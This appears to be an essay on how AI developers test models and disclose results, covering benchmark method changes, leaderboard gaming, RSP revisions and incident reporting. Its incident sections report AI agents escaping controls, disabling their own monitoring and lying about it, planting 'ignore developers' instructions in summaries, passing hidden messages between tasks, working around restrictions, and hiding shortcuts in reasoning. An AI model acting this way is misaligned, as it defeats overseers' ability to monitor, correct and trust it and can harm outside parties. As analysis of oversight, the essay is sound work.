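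The 23 missing problems alone could matter. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 would score between 76% and 81% on all 500, depending on how it did on the rest. By comparison, the best published score rose by only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI stopped using the test. Such changes in method can have innocent explanations, including the rush before a launch, but readers who compare the headline scores will mistake some of them for progress.

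Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models by having visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models, and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

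To see how much a company could gain by publishing only its higher score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model on LMArena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores will tend to report one that overstates the model's performance.

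The size of the benefit is less certain. LMArena put it at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would gradually remove it. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger figures, but LMArena pointed out that these depended on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. When votes are few, noise alone can produce a sizeable bias. With margins as wide as those in the identical-copy experiment, about 21 points either way, the highest score among 27 identical models would be roughly 20 points too high on average. Both parties had an interest in the dispute, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

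Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer could test privately. As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately and shares those results only with them. But it marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release, which corrects the published score but leaves the discarded ones undisclosed.

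Developers want high scores for coding and chat because customers pay for those abilities. In a test for dangerous ability, a developer usually gains from a low score, so it is tempted to use plain tools, stop early and report an average. Lowering a score is also easier than inflating one. A company can lower its bioweapons results simply by making less effort, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the model or the testing was weak. Tests of safeguards are more like the leaderboard, because the developer wants a high score and can gain by trying several versions and publishing the best. Arena's remedy would suit both kinds of safety test if somebody repeated them with new tasks after the developer had chosen what to release.

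### When the model recognises the tester

The person running a test can also affect the answers. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, which gives evidence that models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. The researchers gave Claude models 280 user identities, mainly through the email address and memory file that a coding tool supplies. The identities formed four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. In each task, the models received the same set of about 100 items under every identity. The tasks were to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

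With well-known AI figures rather than ordinary users, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. Invented people at the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Claude outright refused well-known AI figures as a group about as often as ordinary users.

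The pattern extends beyond Claude. Askell's name lowered stated confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The effect is also becoming harder to detect, because the latest Claude and GPT models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3% of their written reasoning, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.5.

These effects are small compared with those of a new harness or a larger budget. The researchers chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot study and dropped others that hadn't, so the averages probably overstate how much identity matters across all tasks. Most of the tasks measured what models say about themselves, not what they do in dangerous work.

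Even so, a developer's employee who tests a model while logged in with a company address may see slightly different behaviour than a customer would. Hiring an outsider doesn't remove the problem. In a repeat of the study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the second-largest shift came from an invented employee of Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. When the researchers described invented users as people who test Claude for misbehaviour, the shifts were sometimes larger than those for famous researchers.

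Testers can disguise or vary their identities, but that won't help if the questions look like a test. Interviewed in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when nothing signals that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen.

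### The case for the developer's own tests

A weak test by an outside evaluator can mislead as badly as a convenient one by the developer, and developers often know how to avoid the weakness. GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's simulated company networks when the harness condenses earlier work so that important details stay available. An outside evaluator who left out this feature would underestimate how well the model could hack for a skilled customer. In its playbook, OpenAI calls this kind of avoidable weakness "a measurement failure".

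Outsiders can also overestimate a model. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After human reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Scores can also hide other problems. Apollo, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52% of cases its reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested. Apollo could see this only because OpenAI had given it access to the reasoning.

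OpenAI's main advice is to match the method to the claim. To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might reasonably build. To compare models, they should keep the set-up the same. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. OpenAI also wants reports to disclose the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and the checks for cheating.

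Much of this works against OpenAI's own interests, because stronger elicitation produces more alarming scores. Some of it is more convenient for OpenAI, which asks outsiders to include its own coding agent, Codex, in tests of its models and warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a weakness in safeguards. Both points are reasonable. But a developer that knows how to run the better test may not do so when a high score would delay a release, and the more the test depends on inside knowledge, the harder it is for anyone else to tell.

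### Honest changes and convenient ones

Developers have to change their methods as models improve, so a change isn't suspicious in itself. An honest change has a reason that would hold whatever the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives such a reason. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve consistently, and the company found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. It also showed that GPT-5.2 and two rivals' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI may have been glad to leave a test on which progress had slowed, but outsiders can check its examples.

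Running the old and new methods side by side shows how a change affected the result. Anthropic published both sets of virology scores for Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and METR re-tested older models when it changed its tasks and software. Announcing a change in advance helps for the same reason as pre-registration. Anthropic announced that it would retire the DNA-screening test because a high score might not mean the designs would work, but it still reported the result for Mythos 5.1.

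Corrections that embarrass the developer are another good sign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said the company had trained the model only on the public training problems of a reasoning benchmark. The corrected version says the company had also used the public test problems, and replaces the scores in one chart with results from a set the model hadn't been trained on.

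Readers can also compare how much effort a developer put into different tests. A developer that gives its model the best tools and many hours on coding tests, but a bare set-up and one try on bioweapons tests, should explain why. Several changes that all make the model look safer deserve more suspicion than any one of them alone, even if each has a plausible reason.

Anthropic recently changed its tests of AI research. It didn't run its older automated tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them. That is a sound reason to drop them, but Anthropic admits that losing them has lowered its confidence. Much of the remaining evidence consists of staff impressions and confidential internal measures. Anthropic has also built a new test, CoBench, in which a model must find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers once solved. It expects that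 a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that it can't replace them. Once a later model reaches 85%, Anthropic will no longer be able to make this argument unless it raises the threshold.

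## Who decides what gets published?

Anthropic's two sets of virology scores and OpenAI's correction for refusals are public only because the companies chose to publish them. A developer decides what goes into a system card, when to release it, what to redact and how to summarize it, so the developer can mislead readers without writing anything false.

In October 2026, Google reported that during a training run it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), the shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google published both figures. If it had published only the first, readers would have seen a large improvement in honesty where there was none.

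Developers normally publish a system card on the day they release a model, by which time their staff may have used it for weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, quotes OpenAI as saying that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have done no better.

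### How complete are the reports?

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological weapons ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) presented it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria are in six groups, which cover the threat, the construction of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the human comparison and the interpretation. The last group includes awkward questions, such as what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. STREAM scores measure the quality of the reporting and not of the test, so a developer can score well by fully describing a bad test.

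*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately scored each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then settled disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

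No report came close to a full account of any test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria counted in the study's totals, 16 had each been at least partly met by at least one company, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. None had met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating concretely what would prove the conclusion wrong.

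Some of the gaps affected what a reader would conclude. OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of the virology test, in which a model picks one correct answer, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would therefore have seen no progress on a dangerous ability that had improved. This was hardly concealment, since OpenAI had named the format it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation.

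Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they took the harder version, but it is still more worrying than Google's chart.

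The study is limited because its three authors also helped write STREAM, and because the companies published their reports before that standard existed. Some later reports are fuller. OpenAI's card for Astra gives numerical warning levels, and Anthropic, with its 85% mark for CoBench, comes close to stating what would prove its conclusion wrong.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined far more results in much less depth. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, listed details that should accompany a score, and built software to check for those details in public records. Their database, described in June 2026, holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

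For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. The most basic settings are the limit on the length of an answer, which was missing in 95.6% of cases, and the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary and was missing in 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' records for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

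Readers can rarely check one report against another, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results. Noise or differences in set-up could explain many of these gaps, but readers can't tell without the test settings.

These figures reflect the makeup of the database as well as the developers' behavior. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or three of 28 items. But the researchers had matching documentation records for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably scored badly because it had no record. The results also cover public benchmarks of every kind, whereas the tests that matter most for a safety claim are often private. Independent reporting was comparatively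 common on public safety benchmarks.

User demand doesn't seem to make developers publish missing safety information. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Many safety sections, however, contained only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, without describing a test or a failure. More popular models weren't better documented, and the amount of safety information depended mostly on who had built the model. Counting keywords is a crude measure, but the result is a problem for the theory that buyers will treat silence as bad news and so force developers to disclose more, since developers on Hugging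 Face seem to lose few downloads by saying little.

### Grading companies on openness

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on "information sharing". Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) and a specification of how the model should behave. OpenAI published only a specification.

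Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including answers to a survey that five of the nine companies returned. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. It can't verify what the companies say, and acknowledges that it has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

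The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge. In its report, it urges companies to keep earlier promises to pause development, and concludes that the credibility of AI safety can no longer rest on self-governance. It says that it chose panel members without conflicts of interest, but one of them runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. The institute's aims also affect the grade for information sharing, so a company that published every test result could still lose marks for its politics. The ten indicators for that grade include whether a company answered the institute's own survey, how it engages with safety legislation, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

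The broad ranking probably holds despite these objections, because the gap between the top three companies and the rest is wide and the institute publishes its evidence. Small differences mean less, since the report gives OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another. A B+ for information sharing doesn't mean that a system card is complete.

### Confessions and delays

The incident reports of 2026 are a better test of openness than a grade, because they contain news that most companies would rather not publish. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents (AI models that act on their own), most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, it described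 two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which made its testing harder.

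The most convincing disclosures concern events that outsiders would probably never have discovered, such as Google's training error. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes several others among OpenAI's six cases of 16 September. An unreleased model in the Astra family had written instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Models in training had also used an internal software store as a message board, exchanging requests and answers between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI could have kept these cases to itself, because no victim or journalist could have exposed them.

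A damaging disclosure can also benefit the company that makes it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator thezvi praised OpenAI for a candid report on an internal model that it had taken offline. He added that OpenAI didn't share the report on its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype. Like Astra's Critical rating, a report of danger can double as an advertisement. Companies that expect regulation may also want a reputation for frankness before it arrives. Neither motive makes the reports less accurate, but a company that publishes one isn't necessarily acting against its own interests.

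Incidents that affected outsiders reflect less well on the developers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a report in The Business Times, the police called the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

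In another case, OpenAI did not confirm its part in an incident involving its agents' activity on a German wiki until after outside reporting (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing.

These delays can have two causes, which call for different remedies. A company may not notice what its model has done, or it may notice and wait to disclose it. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it had lacked security controls that could catch such incidents, and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. Late detection isn't dishonest, but it still weakens a safety claim, because a developer can't report misbehaviour it doesn't know about. Waiting is more direct evidence against letting a developer control publication. If the Reuters report is right, the wiki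 case is an example of waiting.

OpenAI's nineteen reports could be nearly everything it found or only a small part of it. OpenAI may also have more to report because it monitors its agents more closely than its rivals do. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore penalise those that look hardest for them.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting on itself

After the wiki incident, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published its own standards in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose cases of *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

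Under the framework, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants to publish and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI says the framework favours transparency even when it is unclear how much an incident matters.

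Voluntary rules like these can cover cases that the law misses. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed has reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that the wiki incident fits neither category well. Reports of near misses and strange behaviour in training are useful to other developers, and publishing them early may prevent accidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed.

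OpenAI's staff still decide whether an event counts as misalignment, whether it needs an investigation and how large that investigation should be. The short deadlines don't help until somebody notices and flags the case. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework dates from about 11 months earlier, in October 2025.

The slow track is the weakest part. OpenAI expects to use it mainly for complex cases involving third parties, so the outsiders with the most at stake may wait longest. The Medicare breach would be an obvious candidate. There are good reasons to delay a full public account of such a case, including the need to find out what the agent reached and to let the owner repair the system. But a deadline for telling the affected organisation privately would still allow that delay.

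*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists seven ways reporting systems differ, including who submits and receives reports, how rules are enforced, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. In OpenAI's system, OpenAI submits, receives, investigates and publishes the reports, and its leaders hear appeals. OpenAI says it wants to work with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators on more objective criteria. These would reduce its discretion if it accepted them.

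### What an omission tells a reader

How much a reader can infer from a missing detail depends on how often honest developers leave it out. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous and that a developer with a dangerous model omits an unwelcome result 90% of the time. If developers with safe models also omit that kind of result 80% of the time, because nobody expects them to report it, the omission raises the chance of danger only to 22%. If they omit it just 10% of the time, the chance rises to 69%. These figures are invented, but they show why a standard such as STREAM could be useful even without legal force, since readers can infer more from an omission once most developers report the item.

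By this reasoning, a reader of the spring 2025 reports could infer little from the seven criteria that no company met. Google DeepMind's omission of an expert baseline for virology was more unusual, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both included one. But Reed and colleagues could find the experts' scores elsewhere, so carelessness is at least as likely as concealment. An omission is more suspicious if the developer alone has the information, reported it for its previous model, and gives no reason for dropping it.

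Security justifies withholding some details, such as certain sample questions about making a pathogen or the full prompts that drew out a dangerous answer. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, because later models may be trained on them. Reed and colleagues reply that a single example, with sensitive parts removed, would usually show readers what a test measures without much risk to security or to the test.

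The same excuse doesn't apply to most of what the reports left out. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many times a developer ran a test, how it recruited the human experts, how many days its staff had to interpret the results, or which score would have changed the company's mind. A developer that withholds such details is more likely to be saving itself work or criticism than protecting the public.

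McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give truly dangerous details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues gave full credit for redactions handled this way. The method works only if the third party is free to write an unfavourable statement, which depends on its contract with the developer. It also suits incidents less well than tests, because an incident may have a victim who needs the details more than any reviewer does. A company may be right not to publicise a security hole until it is fixed, but it should tell the system's owner at once.

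## Do companies keep the limits they set for themselves?

A threshold has no effect until someone at the company declares that a model has crossed it. Even then, the company may grant itself an exception or rewrite the rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that declaration, and the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

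The officer also decides what unclear wording in the policy means. The version of Anthropic's policy in force since 8 July 2026 provides some checks. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic must publish any change to the policy by the day it takes effect, but it need not give advance notice.

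### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", which called for stronger safeguards as models became more capable. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

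Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

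The early record of compliance is mixed, and most of it comes from Anthropic itself. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified test tasks, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and did not design the tests in one area to provide the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but leaving out elicitation techniques could have hidden a dangerous ability. The new version of the policy doubled the time allowed between rounds of tests to six months.

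The policy had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices make weapons. It activated the third safety level, which called for stronger security and stronger defences against jailbreaks. Anthropic met its security limit partly by redefining it. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude threats from all sophisticated insiders, instead of only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

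The defences against jailbreaks are better evidence that a self-set limit can work. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant without something like the policy. Many departments had to build and maintain classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Having a public goal helped staff with other priorities cooperate. Karnofsky isn't sure that the result was worth the effort, which makes his account more believable.

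### Why Anthropic removed it

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Had the model crossed it, Anthropic would have been required to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. The change weakened Anthropic's obligations less than the timing suggests, because the company had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by such models, and it published a report for Opus 4.6.

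Version 3.0 also removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned its most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. These recommendations include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

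Karnofsky gives other reasons too. He writes that a unilateral pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that the security the old policy implied was out of reach without halting development, perhaps for years. He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone into action, because of what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Nine months after activating its third safety level, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from novices was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. A company that stopped work on evidence like this might seem to be raising a false alarm.

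Karnofsky's most important argument concerns the honesty of the tests. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. In the theory of persuasion, a developer facing a strict standard has to run a better test, but that result assumes the developer reports truthfully to a separate regulator. When a company both runs the test and imposes the penalty on itself, a harsher penalty gives it more reason to doubt an unwelcome result.

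Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also think the promise was useful, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They expect less reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is high and justifies going ahead. They add that Anthropic could have made other promises without giving up much, such as requiring the board's approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability.

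In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. This concession is substantial because people who chose an employer or argued against regulation in the belief that the policy was binding can't take those decisions back.

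### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports must cover certain models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must also seek outside review of some reports.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold for AI research meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity, and that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

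Some changes since February tightened the policy and others loosened it. Anthropic now discloses the existence of every redaction in the public Risk Report. But in version 3.0 it promised the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance. In version 3.4 it promises that report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. This matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

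In May, Anthropic made its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons easier to meet in one way and harder in another. The February version covered a model that could significantly help threat actors, such as an expert-backed team, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new version, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of the new threshold. The model might have met the old requirement for "help" because it saves experts time, though perhaps not the old requirement for damage.

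The Risk Reports have exposed weaknesses that the old policy might not have. METR reviewed the first report's section on automated research, although Anthropic's rule did not yet require an outside review. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the second report, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice earlier, even though maintaining such classifiers is one of the few promises that version 3.0 made unconditional.

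The Roadmap is easier to satisfy, because Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared the system's results with those of outsiders who searched for jailbreaks in return for rewards. The goal did at least have a measurable pass mark, which Anthropic published in advance.

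### The threshold that Anthropic crossed

The new policy faced its hardest test in November 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August had covered models in use up to 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of AI progress "by less than a factor of 2". The policy's threshold is a doubling. METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Both statements can be true, but readers of the public version could not tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2.

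METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can't easily judge for themselves. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up.

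Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns a trend, but Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

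The declaration supports both sides of the argument about version 3.0. The old policy had a very similar threshold, and according to Karnofsky, crossing it would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. Anthropic declared the crossing less than nine months after it removed that requirement, as one would expect if the requirement had been discouraging honest declarations. But critics can say just as fairly that the company dropped its limit shortly before the limit would have applied. Anthropic's plans for this threshold under the current policy do not require it to stop. It plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour, and publish Risk Reports with outside review.

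On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but favours slowing down. The delay shows that a company can hold a model back without having promised to. Anthropic still decides how long the delay lasts and what standard must be met to end it.

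### When a competitor's behaviour changes the rule

All three leading developers have made allowances in their frameworks for what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended some protections for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

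By contrast, Anthropic's clauses can only add to its duties. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model past the threshold for AI research, it must make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and delay until it can. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their safety or delay. If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

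| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares that a model has crossed a threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company's own assessors and governance bodies |
| Who may accept the remaining risk | The same two people; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Leadership, though the board can reverse its decision | The company's governance bodies |
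| Who may rewrite the rule | The board, after consulting the Trust | Leadership | The company |
| What competitors' behaviour can do | Add a duty to improve safeguards or delay | Allow weaker safeguards | Make some protections conditional (2025 version) |

The direction matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is usually the case. OpenAI's safeguards then stay at their normal level, because the company can't confirm the facts that would let it lower them. Anthropic's extra duties never begin, because it lacks the strong evidence that would trigger them. Anthropic's two clauses about delay can also easily stop applying because of what other companies do. The first no longer applies if Anthropic has even one close rival, and the second if even one rival is careless.

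### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

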